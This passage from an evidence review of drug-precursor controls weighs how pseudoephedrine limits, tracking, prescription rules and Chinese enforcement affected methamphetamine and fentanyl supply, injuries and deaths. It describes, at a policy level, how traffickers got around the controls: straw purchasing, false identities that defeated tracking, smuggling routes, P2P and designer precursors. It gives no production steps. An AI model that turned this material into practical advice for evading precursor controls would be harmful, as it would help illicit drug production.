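Big pharmacy chains planned to adopt the limits nationwide in August 2005. If they did, their shops in states without a law were already following the rules, and comparisons with those states would understate the effect. Dobkin and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 22 states that had acted earlier, and again found a decline in laboratories but not in purity, use or arrests.

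Studies of single states are no more encouraging. After Texas passed its law in 2005, treatment admissions there did not change, and after Oklahoma passed its law in 2004, the share of emergency patients there who tested positive rose by 14–19%.

The lack of change in drug use does not prove that imports replaced the lost production. The DEA estimated that all but the very largest domestic laboratories supplied about 35% of the methamphetamine consumed in the United States in 2004. Losing 26% of those laboratories' production would remove about 9% of the national supply. The drug tests might have missed such a small change even if no one had replaced the lost production.

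### How imports filled the gap

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, tested the import explanation directly, starting with regional differences. If Mexican methamphetamine could replace local production more easily in some regions than in others, the same law should have affected local laboratories unevenly. Laboratory seizures fell most in the middle of the country. A plausible reason is that imports already dominated the market near the Mexican border and were costly to deliver to the most distant states, so the middle had the most room to switch to them.

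They then built an economic model of competition between local and Mexican producers, and used laboratory seizures and drug prices to estimate that the laws had raised local production costs by 114–190%. The Mexican share of the market rose from around 60% to 75–85% in the areas nearest the border, and from 40% to 60–75% in the most distant areas.

The last step was to run the model again without letting buyers switch to imports. Comparing the two versions gave the estimate that imports cancelled 62–83% of the price increase. For example, if the limits would have raised the price of a gram from $50 to $100 without imports, the price with imports would have risen only to between $58.50 and $69. The 62–83% figure is not quite a displacement share, because it describes prices, not the amount sold.

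The two studies still conflict. According to Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that the remaining price rise was 30–35% near the border and 40–55% in the places farthest from it. A 30% rise on a $49 gram would be about $15, far more than anything Dobkin and colleagues found. Dobkin and colleagues' figures come directly from undercover purchases, while Freylejer and Orr's result also depends on assumptions about how producers compete. The direct measurement is probably the better guide to what buyers paid, and the model is more useful for explaining why a rule that more than doubled local costs had so little effect on street prices.

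Seizure data are also consistent with production moving to Mexico. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the southwestern US border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%, though either increase could be due to better policing.

### Small producers in Europe and Australia

Retail limits should have been most likely to shrink the methamphetamine market in the Czech Republic, where it consisted mostly of small producers who bought medicine in pharmacies. The country tightened its rules in 2009, but neither arrests nor non-fatal poisonings fell. Petruželka and Barták found that organised criminal groups and foreign nationals became more involved in the trade, bringing in precursors from neighbouring countries. They warn that such groups cause harms of their own, so a market of the same size may have become more harmful.

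In 2005, the Australian state of Queensland began linking its pharmacies' records of pseudoephedrine sales under a scheme called Project STOP. Arrests for producing methamphetamine did not change, while arrests for supplying it rose by 88. Police found slightly fewer laboratories at first, then many more once 90% of pharmacies had joined. The increase in laboratories found may be a sign of success, since sales records help police find them.

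The treatment figures are harder to explain. Admissions rose by about 33 in the month after Project STOP began, fell modestly for more than two years after a stricter rule in January 2006, and rose by about 32 when reporting became compulsory in 2008. Recording pharmacy sales should not make more people seek treatment within weeks, so changes in policing or treatment services probably explain part of the increases. Researchers also cite imports, including high-purity methamphetamine from Asia, as a reason Project STOP achieved so little.

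### Straw purchasing and sales tracking

The US decline in home laboratories did not last. Laboratory incidents more than doubled between 2007 and 2010, to over 15,000. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites law enforcement officials who attribute the rise to a simpler way of making small batches and to straw purchasing. Mexico was restricting its own producers in those years, so a shortage of imports may also have made home production more attractive.

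Straw purchasing means buying something for someone who cannot or does not want to buy it themselves. In the pseudoephedrine trade, where police call it smurfing, several people each buy the legal maximum and pass the boxes on to a producer. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. Some groups consisted of a drug user's friends and relatives. Others sold to brokers, who supplied Mexican organisations running very large laboratories in California.

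In the first seven months of 2012, the main electronic tracking system blocked about 500,000 purchases in 17 states, or 2.6% of all attempts. Some of the blocked customers presumably wanted the medicine for bad colds, and others could send someone else to buy it. The system applies the limit to each identity, so it cannot stop a group whose members each stay within the limit. False documents make it even less effective. In one Tennessee case, a ring of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the system blocked only one purchase.

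Laboratory incidents in Kentucky, which introduced tracking in June 2008, rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. Tennessee and Oklahoma, which had used tracking since 2006, also saw large increases. GAO concludes that tracking has not reduced laboratory incidents, but its comparison doesn't show whether they might have risen even faster without it. The simpler production method was spreading at the same time.

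Tracking systems that block purchases over the limit also created an unexpected problem for investigators. The older systems in Indiana and Tennessee recorded these purchases without stopping them, which gave police evidence of an offence and grounds for a search warrant. Blocking the sale prevents the offence, so police no longer get that evidence.

Pseudoephedrine manufacturers pay for the main tracking system through their trade association, which has campaigned against requiring prescriptions, a stricter alternative. Freeman and colleagues report that the association spent an average of about $1.4 million a year on lobbying from 2010 to 2015.

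Laboratory incidents declined again after 2010, to 9,338 in 2014, and Freeman and colleagues suggest that additional state controls helped. The 2011 figure is probably too low, because the DEA ran out of money for cleaning up laboratories that February, and police had to report a laboratory only if the DEA paid for its cleanup. Cheap imports are another possible reason for the decline. Macau Daily Times' *US meth users turning to cheaper Mexican-made drug* (2014) reports that laboratory seizures fell by 40% or more in several Midwestern states where use of the drug remained high.

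Worldwide, methamphetamine seizures also tripled between 2014 and 2024 while the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94%, according to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*. Some of that fall reflects a narrower definition of a laboratory, but production has also become larger in scale and moved to countries with weaker controls.

### The prescription rules in Oregon and Mississippi

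Police in Oregon recorded 632 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004. The number fell to 232 in 2005, after the state moved pseudoephedrine behind the counter, and to 43 in 2007, after it began requiring prescriptions in July 2006. Supporters of prescription rules often cite the full drop from 2004 to 2007, but Cunningham's team found no additional effect from the prescription rule, since there were hardly any incidents left for it to reduce.

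Mississippi is a much better test, because it still had 937 incidents in 2010, the year its rule took effect. The number fell to 321 in 2011 and to two in 2014. Cunningham's team estimated an immediate drop of 50%, with no comparable change in nearby states. A later study, by Scott Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, compared Mississippi with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. They estimated that the rule prevented 2,637 small laboratories in two years, a 77% reduction. They found no effect on the price of methamphetamine, so the drug was probably about as easy to buy as before.

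Purchase limits and tracking failed because people could get around them by recruiting more buyers. Prescription rules made this much harder, since each buyer needed a doctor's approval, but users could still turn to imports.

### Fires, children and people with colds

Home methamphetamine laboratories cause harm that imported methamphetamine does not cause in the country where it is used. Chemicals catch fire or explode, and GAO cites an estimate that methamphetamine laboratories account for 25–35% of patients in burn units, though hospitals often cannot confirm the cause because patients hide it. Each pound of the drug produced leaves five or six pounds of toxic waste, which producers tend to pour down drains or dump outdoors. Residues in walls and carpets can endanger later residents.

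Police recorded more than 21,000 children affected by methamphetamine laboratories between 2002 and 2011. In Tennessee, officials took 1,625 children from homes with laboratories in five years and spent about $70 million on their foster care. Some of those children would have needed care anyway, because their parents would have used methamphetamine even without a laboratory in the house. The fires and contamination are easier to attribute to the laboratories.

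A rule that closes laboratories can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't reduce drug use. Removing a laboratory's chemicals typically costs $2,500 to $10,000, according to GAO, so clearing the 2,637 laboratories that Mississippi's rule is thought to have prevented would have cost between $6.6 million and $26 million. The true saving on removal may be nearer the bottom of that range, because the newer laboratories were very small. The range also excludes the costs of burns, foster care and repairing contaminated homes, with repairs costing around $50,000 for an average site.

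The US benefits also came partly from moving harm to Mexico. Mexican laboratories produce toxic waste too, and larger ones produce more of it, so some of the fires and contamination that American towns avoided probably occurred near Mexican towns instead. None of the US studies includes that harm.

The controls also inconvenience people who buy these drugs for a blocked nose. Purchase limits mostly take up their time, since they have to ask at the counter and show identification. A prescription rule is more burdensome, though patients do not always need to see a doctor in person. GAO found no substantial increase in the workload of doctors and pharmacists in Oregon and Mississippi, but it could not estimate the overall cost to patients.

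The economist Alex Brill estimated that a national prescription rule would cost $59 million in extra doctor visits, lost work and higher prices. The manufacturers' association paid for his report, and Freeman and colleagues say it offers little evidence for its figures. Even if $59 million is the cost for a single year, Mississippi's share by population would be about $600,000. Mississippi's rule very likely saved more than it cost in the first few years. Oregon's rule almost certainly did not, because it placed the same burden on patients but prevented a few dozen laboratories at most.

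Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, argue that the US controls were probably cost-effective at first, but that producers gradually found other sources while people with colds could not avoid the rules. The accumulated costs may eventually have cancelled the early gains. This argument is strongest for retail rules, which affect millions of customers. The bulk laws and company closures mainly burdened a few firms and produced the largest falls in hospital admissions.

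Several governments have since loosened their retail rules. Oregon and Mississippi both dropped the prescription requirement in January 2022, and in 2024 New Zealand allowed pharmacies to sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription for the first time since 2011. These decisions are weak evidence that the rules had failed, because a government may reasonably repeal an effective rule after production has moved abroad. Laboratory counts in Mississippi would be the most informative evidence. If home production returns there, the prescription rule was still preventing it, and if it does not, cheap imports had probably made the rule unnecessary.

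## Did restrictions push drug makers to more dangerous methods and products?

Restrictions pushed methamphetamine producers towards new methods in both Mexico and the United States, but the results were not always more dangerous. Mexican methamphetamine made without ephedrine was weaker at first, and producers needed several years to make it strong again. In the United States, purchase limits favoured a small-batch method that burned more people. US deaths involving methamphetamine later rose greatly, but about 70% of the increase also involved opioids.

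### How Mexican producers replaced ephedrine

Mexico's import limits and the 2007 company closure caused a severe shortage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Methamphetamine*, the average US price of a pure gram of methamphetamine rose from $150 to $284 during 2007, while average purity fell from 57% to 41%. Some wholesalers who previously could get 20 pounds could get only 10.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* describes how Mexican producers had adapted by late 2008. Some smuggled ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from China and India through Africa, Europe and South America. Argentina's ephedrine imports, for instance, rose from 5 tonnes in 2006 to 26 tonnes in 2007. Others brought in closely related chemicals that customs inspectors did not recognise. The lasting change was a switch to P2P, a different precursor that let producers do without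 ephedrine.

In one week of December 2007, Mexican authorities seized two large laboratories that used P2P. The DEA estimated that the bigger one could make 5,500 pounds of methamphetamine a month, more than US authorities seized along the whole southwestern border that year.

In *Statement of Scott Oulton* (2025), the DEA's head of forensic science testified that producers preferred P2P in the 1980s and moved to pseudoephedrine in the 1990s because it gave a stronger drug. The controls therefore sent them back to a method they had largely abandoned as inferior. By 2010, P2P accounted for most of the methamphetamine available in the United States, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*.

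### Weaker at first, then strong again

Methamphetamine comes in two mirror-image forms, and the d form is a much stronger stimulant than the l form. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine yield only the d form, while the P2P method yields equal amounts of both. A sample can therefore be almost pure methamphetamine and still be weak, so analysts track potency separately from purity.

*Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) examined monthly records of US drug samples from January 2000 to April 2011. Samples with an unequal mixture of the drug's two forms, d and l, rose from about 4% of methamphetamine samples before Mexico's controls to about 37% in 2010. Samples of the d form fell sharply, then partly recovered in the West but hardly at all in the central and southern states. Heroin, cocaine and marijuana samples generally did not change.

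The team concluded that a sizeable part of the US supply had become less harmful, because weaker drugs usually cause less dependence. If so, h was below one for several years, meaning each displaced gram did less harm than the gram it replaced. But the study did not measure dependence or overdoses, and some users may have taken more to compensate. Giommoni's doubts about the January 2005 starting date also apply here.

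Producers eventually learned to convert the mixture into nearly pure d-methamphetamine. DEA samples averaged 40% purity in 2001 and have averaged about 95% since 2013, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Why should we be concerned about meth?*. The average was 96.6% in 2022 (DEA, *CY 2022 Methamphetamine Profiling Program*, 2025), 95.5% in 2023 (DEA, *CY 2023 Methamphetamine Annual Report*, 2025), and 95.2% in 2024 (DEA, *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report*, 2025). According to all three DEA reports, potency matches purity, so almost all of the drug is now the strong form.

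At least one large market had methamphetamine nearly as pure as today's before most of the controls existed. Dobkin and Nicosia put purity in California at about 90% just before the company closure of 1995. Oulton gives a much lower average of 37% for crystalline methamphetamine in the early 1990s, and different samples or dates may explain the gap.

### How much of the rise in deaths came from the new method?

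US overdose deaths in a category made up mostly of methamphetamine deaths rose from 547 in 1999 to 34,855 in 2023, according to *Methamphetamine and Cocaine Overdose Deaths in the United States, 1999-2023* (2025). Most of the increase came after 2011, when there were 2,266 deaths.

Nobody has estimated how many of these deaths are due to the change of method, but death certificates help to narrow the range. Spencer, Miniño and Garnett (2023), in *Co-involvement of Opioids in Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Cocaine and Psychostimulants, 2011–2021*, divided the deaths by whether an opioid was also involved:

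| Deaths per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an opioid | 0.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Without an opioid | 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| All (rounded separately) | 0.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

About 70% of the increase therefore involved opioids, mainly because fentanyl had spread through the drug supply. Dealers do not seem to have been mixing fentanyl into methamphetamine on a large scale. Tanz, Miller and colleagues, in *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Stimulants*, note that services that test drugs for users rarely find opioids in stimulants, which suggests that most of the people who died had chosen to take both.

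Many people who died after using methamphetamine with fentanyl might have died from fentanyl alone. *Estimating changes in overdose death rates from increasing methamphetamine supply in Ohio* (Rosenblum, Ondocsin and colleagues, 2024) used crime laboratory data to test whether more methamphetamine meant more overdose deaths of all kinds. The overall risk of death did not change or fell slightly as methamphetamine became more common, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Impact of Changes in Expansion of Methamphetamine Supply*. These are averages for one state, and they do not show that the combination is safer than fentanyl alone.

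The other 30% of the increase was in deaths without opioids. Better record-keeping explains a little of it, because death certificates named a specific drug in 75% of overdose deaths in 2011 and 95% in 2021. If the unnamed drugs were similar to the named ones, the true rise in deaths without opioids was about fivefold instead of nearly sevenfold.

Heavier use must account for some of the rest. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) cites an estimate that the number of people using methamphetamine daily or almost daily grew from 161,000 in 2016 to 310,000 in 2019. Nearly 40% of the people who died from stimulants without opioids had a history of heart disease, which long-term use can cause.

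The timing is also evidence against potency as the main cause. Purity had reached about 95% by 2013, so it had little room to rise during the years when deaths increased most. NCHS's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026) reports that the death rate for this group of drugs fell by 19.8% in 2024. Purity barely changed that year.

A stronger drug therefore probably caused well under 30% of the increase directly, unless it also made the combination with fentanyl much deadlier. The new method may have done more damage indirectly, because producers no longer had to rely on the few factories that make ephedrine and could make far more of the drug and sell it cheaply. But nobody knows how large the industry would have become if producers had kept their old precursor.

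The drug policy magazine Filter explains that the d form of methamphetamine produces the psychoactive effects and is the same molecule whichever method the producer uses. Some writers blame the P2P product itself for a wave of psychosis. Treatment Magazine's *What Is P2P Meth?* says it causes paranoia and hallucinations where older methamphetamine caused euphoria. Larger doses and more frequent use are a simpler explanation, although an unidentified contaminant is possible.

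### Small batches and burns in the United States

While Mexican producers were building larger laboratories, American producers were making smaller batches. Purchase limits encouraged this, because people who could buy only a few boxes of cold medicine needed a method that worked with that amount. Of the 1,605 US laboratories that police seized in the first half of 2008, 98% had a capacity of less than a pound per batch.

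The limits reduced injuries at first. Iowa restricted pseudoephedrine in May 2005, and police there seized 20 laboratories a month in 2006, down from 120 a month in 2004. Burke, Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Pseudoephedrine legislation decreases methamphetamine laboratory-related burns*, compared the months after the law with the same months of 2004 and found a drastic fall in burns.

The small-batch method became popular around 2008 and reversed some of this gain. Explosions had led to the discovery of one in five earlier laboratories, according to *Injury associated with methamphetamine use*, but people could often escape a fire in a basement or shed. Producers using the new method typically hold the container close to their bodies, so a fire burns them from the waist to the face (Associated Press, 2012).

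The best injury data come from Melnikova, Orr and colleagues, in *Injuries from Methamphetamine-Related Chemical Incidents*, who studied 1,325 fires, spills and similar incidents in five states. They report that burns rose from 7% of injured people in 2005–2007 to 44% in 2008–2012. The starting point was unusually low, though, because burns had made up 25% in 2001–2004. Since the periods differ in length, yearly averages calculated from their figures give a clearer picture:

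| Average per year, five states | 2001–2004 | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents (approximate) | 167 | 73 | 87 |
| People injured | 14.3 | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| People with burns | 3.5 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| People admitted to hospital | 2.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Children injured | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Police injured | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The total number of people injured did not rise after 2008, but more of them had burns or needed hospital admission. Injuries to children and police became less common, so producers probably suffered more of the harm. The numbers are small, the reporting system changed during the last period, and many incidents in private homes were never recorded.

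*Resurgence of methamphetamine related burns and injuries* (2013) compares 18 burn patients, most of whom had used the small-batch method, with 29 who had used an earlier method. The first group's burns were not significantly larger, but these patients had more operations, longer hospital stays and higher charges. So the purchase limits may have made each injury more expensive to treat, even where they reduced the number of injuries.

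Stricter rules in one state may also have moved some home production to a neighbouring one. Melnikova and colleagues note that incidents increased in Louisiana after Mississippi, which borders it, began requiring prescriptions. They did not test whether the rule caused the increase, and the nationwide spread of the method also affected Louisiana.

Home production eventually declined almost everywhere. Oulton reports that police seized 34 methamphetamine laboratories in the United States in 2024, down from 116 in 2022. He attributes the decline to precursor rules, enforcement and Mexican competition. Few Americans are now likely to suffer burns from making methamphetamine.

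### From listed chemical to designer precursor

Mexican producers' search for replacements is part of a longer contest between producers and the officials who write control lists. Usually, a government lists a precursor and producers switch to an unlisted chemical already in trade. Once officials list that substitute, a chemical supplier may create a designer precursor, which producers can convert into a listed chemical. The designer precursor remains legal to ship until officials identify it, assess it and list it, and by then another may be ready.

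States placed one designer precursor for amphetamine and methamphetamine under international control in 2014, a second in 2019 and a third in 2020. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes a similar pattern among fentanyl producers.

Designer precursors let producers avoid legal controls, but producers have to pay for an extra stage of processing and find a supplier willing to make a chemical with no lawful customers. Once officials list the chemical, it no longer offers a legal advantage to offset these burdens, so a listing can be worthwhile even if producers switch to a replacement. Listing a whole family of chemicals achieves more, because the next substitute then has to be less closely related and may be harder to use.

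Some producers seem to have stopped looking for unlisted substitutes. In 2026, UNODC reported that traffickers had relied increasingly on P2P and related chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After several of those chemicals came under international control, producers in some countries appear to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine after 2022. These two made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized worldwide in 2024.

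Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are also under international control, so a producer who returns to them gives up a legal workaround and goes back to diversion or smuggling. Such a return suggests that the newer listings made the alternatives less attractive. It also suggests that enforcement of the older rules is weak in some places, because producers would otherwise have little reason to go back.

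The evidence for a return is limited, however. Seizures of methamphetamine precursors fell by 85% between 2014 and 2024, so the two-thirds is a share of a much smaller total. Designer precursors may also be missing from the figures because police are less likely to recognise a new chemical than ephedrine. The change has not reached Mexico or Europe, where P2P and related chemicals still dominate seizures. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are most common in Africa and in East and South-East Asia.

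### The MDMA shortage

Users as well as producers can switch. MDMA, the drug usually sold as ecstasy, became scarce in much of Europe around 2009, after tighter controls and large seizures reduced the supply of its main precursor. In 2008, for example, Cambodian authorities destroyed more than 30 tonnes of a plant oil used to make that precursor. Many tablets sold as ecstasy during the shortage contained other stimulants.

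In Britain, many people turned to mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant that shops and websites could sell legally until the government banned it in April 2010. This displacement by product makes the MDMA shortage hard to call a success. The supply of MDMA fell sharply, but many users were taking a drug whose risks doctors knew much less about.

The MDMA shortage was probably not the only reason mephedrone became popular. Mephedrone was also cheap, legal and easy to order, and the cocaine on sale in Britain at the time was often of poor quality. Mephedrone did not disappear when MDMA producers found new precursors and MDMA became plentiful again in the early 2010s. The new MDMA tablets also tended to be stronger than those sold before the shortage. A control that reduced supply for only a few years may therefore have left Britain with an additional drug and stronger MDMA.

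### Does prohibition favour stronger drugs?

The activist Richard Cowan gave the name "iron law of prohibition" to the idea that tougher enforcement leads to stronger drugs. The argument is mainly about bulk. Smugglers run a risk for every gram they carry, so they prefer products that pack more doses into each gram:

Cost per dose = production cost per dose + (enforcement cost per gram ÷ doses per gram)

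Suppose a dose of any drug costs $1 to make and getting a gram past the police costs $10. A weak drug with two doses to the gram then costs $6 a dose, while a strong one with ten doses to the gram costs $2. Without enforcement, both would cost $1 a dose. Enforcement therefore raises the cost of both drugs but makes the strong one much cheaper relative to the weak one.

The argument is strongest when products differ greatly in bulk. During alcohol prohibition in the United States, drinkers shifted from beer towards spirits, which were easier to hide and transport. The best modern case is the shift from heroin to fentanyl, because a small package of fentanyl can supply as many doses as a large shipment of heroin. But fentanyl is also much cheaper to make and needs no poppy fields, so heroin dealers would have been tempted to switch even if smuggling had been easy.

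Precursor controls fit the iron law less well, because they raise the cost of making a drug but not the cost of carrying each gram. They can also force producers to use a worse method or dealers to dilute a scarce product. Methamphetamine purity fell after the US controls of the 1990s and again during the Mexican shortage of 2007, although the iron law predicts a rise. Its defenders could reply that producers need time to respond, and methamphetamine did become stronger later, but it is only slightly purer now than it was in California before the 1995 closure.

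Industrial scale explains methamphetamine's later strength at least as well as restrictions do. According to UNODC's *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, Mexican laboratories have learned to recycle production waste without reducing purity. Low costs also help explain why the drug remains strong after crossing the border. Under the iron law, smugglers have a reason to carry a concentrated product, but street dealers could still dilute it. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* found that retail purity averaged over 90% and prices remained low, which suggests that dealers gained little by diluting such a cheap drug.

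Cannabis is a possible counterexample. DEA (2025) reports that illegal growers are producing the most potent marijuana on record, mostly in states that have legalised the industry. If enforcement were the main cause of high potency, the strongest cannabis should come from places with the strictest rules. The comparison is imperfect because these growers are still breaking the law and may be supplying states where cannabis remains illegal.

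Changes in demand matter too. Most of the people interviewed for *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* considered Mexican methamphetamine better than cocaine, which had always been expensive for them. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that cheap methamphetamine may have contributed to the decline in US cocaine use, which fell even as cocaine production expanded in South America. More opioid users also took up methamphetamine as prescription opioids became harder to get. Among people seeking treatment for heroin dependence, the share who also used methamphetamine rose from one in 50 in 2008 to one in 12 in 2017, according to *The motives and methods of methamphetamine and ‘heroin’ co-use in West Virginia*.

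A drug can kill more people when it becomes more plentiful, even if it doesn't become stronger. Relaxing enforcement could therefore increase deaths, though opponents of prohibition often use the iron law to argue that it would save lives. In *Coca's Return and the American Overdose Fallout*, Du, Hansen and colleagues (2026) estimate that Colombia's cocaine boom caused 1,000–1,500 additional US deaths a year in the late 2010s. They compared US counties where cocaine had been more common before the boom with counties where it had been less common.

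## Did precursor controls cause the fall in fentanyl deaths after 2023?

A shortage of fentanyl probably explains a large part of the fall in US overdose deaths since 2023. Chinese action against precursor sellers may have caused the shortage, but the evidence for that is much weaker, because deaths began to fall before most of the known Chinese measures. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that the 12-month death toll peaked at 112,418 in August 2023 and had dropped by 40.5%, to an estimated 66,937, by April 2026.

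### The move to Mexico

An earlier Chinese control had mostly displaced the trade. Before China began to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, US officials had worried mainly about finished fentanyl shipped directly from China. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) explains that the risk then shifted to Chinese precursors, which Mexican criminal groups used to make the drug themselves.

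US overdose deaths rose from about 92,000 in 2020 to 107,941 in 2022. The pandemic pushed deaths up in those years, so these figures can't show whether the 2019 control saved any lives, but it clearly did not end the supply. It left Mexican producers dependent on Chinese chemical companies, which gave China another chance to interrupt the trade.

### Signs of a shortage

In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov and five colleagues, including Caulkins and Reuter, argued in *Science* that the fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, or sudden loss of supply. Deaths from synthetic opioids had risen more than 25-fold in 15 years. They began falling in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, describes the signs of scarcity the team found in the same period.

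The average purity of fentanyl powder seized by US authorities peaked at roughly 25% in early 2023 and fell to about 11% by the end of 2024. Pill purity also fell and closely tracked the rate of fatal overdoses. Some of the samples came from wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer, so a change in the mix could distort the average, but it would have to affect both powder and pills to explain both declines.

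Street prices did not rise, and Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* (2026) suggests that demand may have shrunk along with supply. But a buyer who pays the same for powder that is 11% fentanyl instead of 25% pays about 2.3 times as much for the fentanyl in it, whereas a drop in demand alone should have made fentanyl cheaper.

The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. A senior US drug enforcement official told the Inter-American Dialogue that seizures were down partly because the Trump administration had moved agents to immigration work. That reassignment could distort later figures, but the 37% fall came before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

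The team also counted Reddit posts about a fentanyl "drought", checking by hand that they referred to fentanyl. Complaints rose in July 2023 and grew so common that moderators temporarily banned them. When the ban ended in mid-2024, complaints surged again. The team acknowledges that Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* also points out that lower purity doesn't prove that dealers sold fewer pills or bags. For overdose deaths, though, the amount of fentanyl in each dose may matter more than the number of doses sold.

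### Why Canada matters

Most illicit fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, while Canadian criminal groups largely make their own. Producers in both countries rely on precursors from China. Opioid deaths, ambulance calls and hospital admissions in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, at almost the same time as American opioid deaths. Canadian laboratories found dealers replacing fentanyl with chemically similar drugs, as they might if fentanyl were scarce. Opioid deaths in Canada fell by 17% in 2024 and continued to fall in the first half of 2025, according to beSpacific's *The Real Reason for the Drop in Fentanyl Overdoses*.

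This comparison counts against several explanations. Tighter US border enforcement or a feud between Mexican cartels should have had little effect on fentanyl made in Canada, and a change in American health policy would not have reduced deaths in Canada.

Comparing Canada with the United States can't exclude causes that the two countries shared. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by three of the paper's authors, notes that fentanyl reached both markets around 2014. Both countries also went through the pandemic. Canadian and American users may therefore have died, quit or become more careful at similar times, even without any action by China.

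The *Science* paper says only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". In a later paper, *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (2026), Midgette and Reuter describe the evidence for a supply shock as strong and the link to China as less certain.

### Did China act early enough?

Biden and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on drug enforcement in November 2023, months after deaths began to fall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* reports that Chinese authorities later arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. The Chinese embassy says the government closed 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. According to Liu, China added three fentanyl precursors to its control list in September 2024 and two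 more in July 2025. Those listings may have prolonged the shortage, but they came too late to have started it.

Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the paper, suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Prescott (2026), in *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't*, supports this from his experience as a Biden official. He says months of quiet diplomacy were already producing results before the summit. But he is defending a policy he helped make, and he doesn't identify a Chinese enforcement action from early 2023.

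Vanda Felbab-Brown, a drug policy researcher at Brookings, doubts that China carried out a secret crackdown. Relations between the United States and China were tense when deaths began to fall, and she argues that Beijing would have wanted to publicise its enforcement. Her objection is good, because a secret crackdown would have earned China little credit in Washington. After the United States charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, Chinese sellers might have become cautious without new orders from Beijing. But fentanyl purity had already peaked by then, so the charges probably came too late to explain the start of the shortage.

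The most direct evidence comes from the DEA's 2025 threat assessment, which says that many fentanyl producers in Mexico were having trouble getting key precursors and that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers. This supports a precursor shortage in 2024, though not necessarily in mid-2023. Enforcement seems to have been uneven. An employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei told reporters that some companies had left the business after 2023, but that sales of controlled chemicals abroad, including to Mexico, continued and were "not much trouble".

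### Other explanations

Deaths from other drugs provide a comparison for testing these explanations. Liu gives the official totals, and subtraction gives the last row.

| US overdose deaths | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 105,007 | 79,384 | 69,973 |
| With a synthetic opioid such as fentanyl | 72,776 | 47,735 | 38,084 |
| Without one | 32,231 | 31,649 | 31,889 |

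Overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids nearly halved, while other overdose deaths barely changed. The main cause must therefore have been specific to fentanyl or the people who take it.

Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal of the University of Pittsburgh argue that the pandemic pushed overdose deaths above a long-term trend, and that they were bound to return to it afterwards. They found that deaths surged after each of three rounds of pandemic stimulus payments, as reported in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (Stobbe, 2026). But the decline began well after lockdowns had ended. *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve* (Friedman, Palamar and colleagues, 2026) found that deaths in 2024 fell well below Burke and Jalal's trend, so a return to it can't be the whole explanation.

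Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, has been available without a prescription in the United States since 2023. If it had caused the decline, ambulance crews should have found many more patients whom bystanders had already treated. Midgette and Reuter report that the share of patients already treated by bystanders rose only from about 16% in early 2022 to 20% in early 2025, partly because of better record-keeping. Meanwhile, the monthly number of ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25–30%. Fewer people seem to have been overdosing, although these records miss anyone whose friends revived them without calling an ambulance. Canada had made naloxone widely available in 2016, but its deaths did not start falling until 2023.

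**Treatment.** In January 2023 Congress removed a special requirement for prescribing buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The monthly number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 in the first year, but the number of patients hardly changed.

*Structural Drivers of the Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths in the US*, a modelling study, attributes the decline to a shrinking population at risk and a death rate that had probably levelled off. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 Americans from 2015 to 2023, and fewer young people now seem to be starting to use it. But deaths alone could hardly have shrunk the population at risk fast enough. A government survey estimated that 816,000 people used fentanyl in 2023, a figure Midgette and Reuter consider far too low. Even if it were correct, 70,000 deaths in a year would remove less than 9% of users. The effect could be larger if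 the people who died were those most likely to overdose, or if many others quit.

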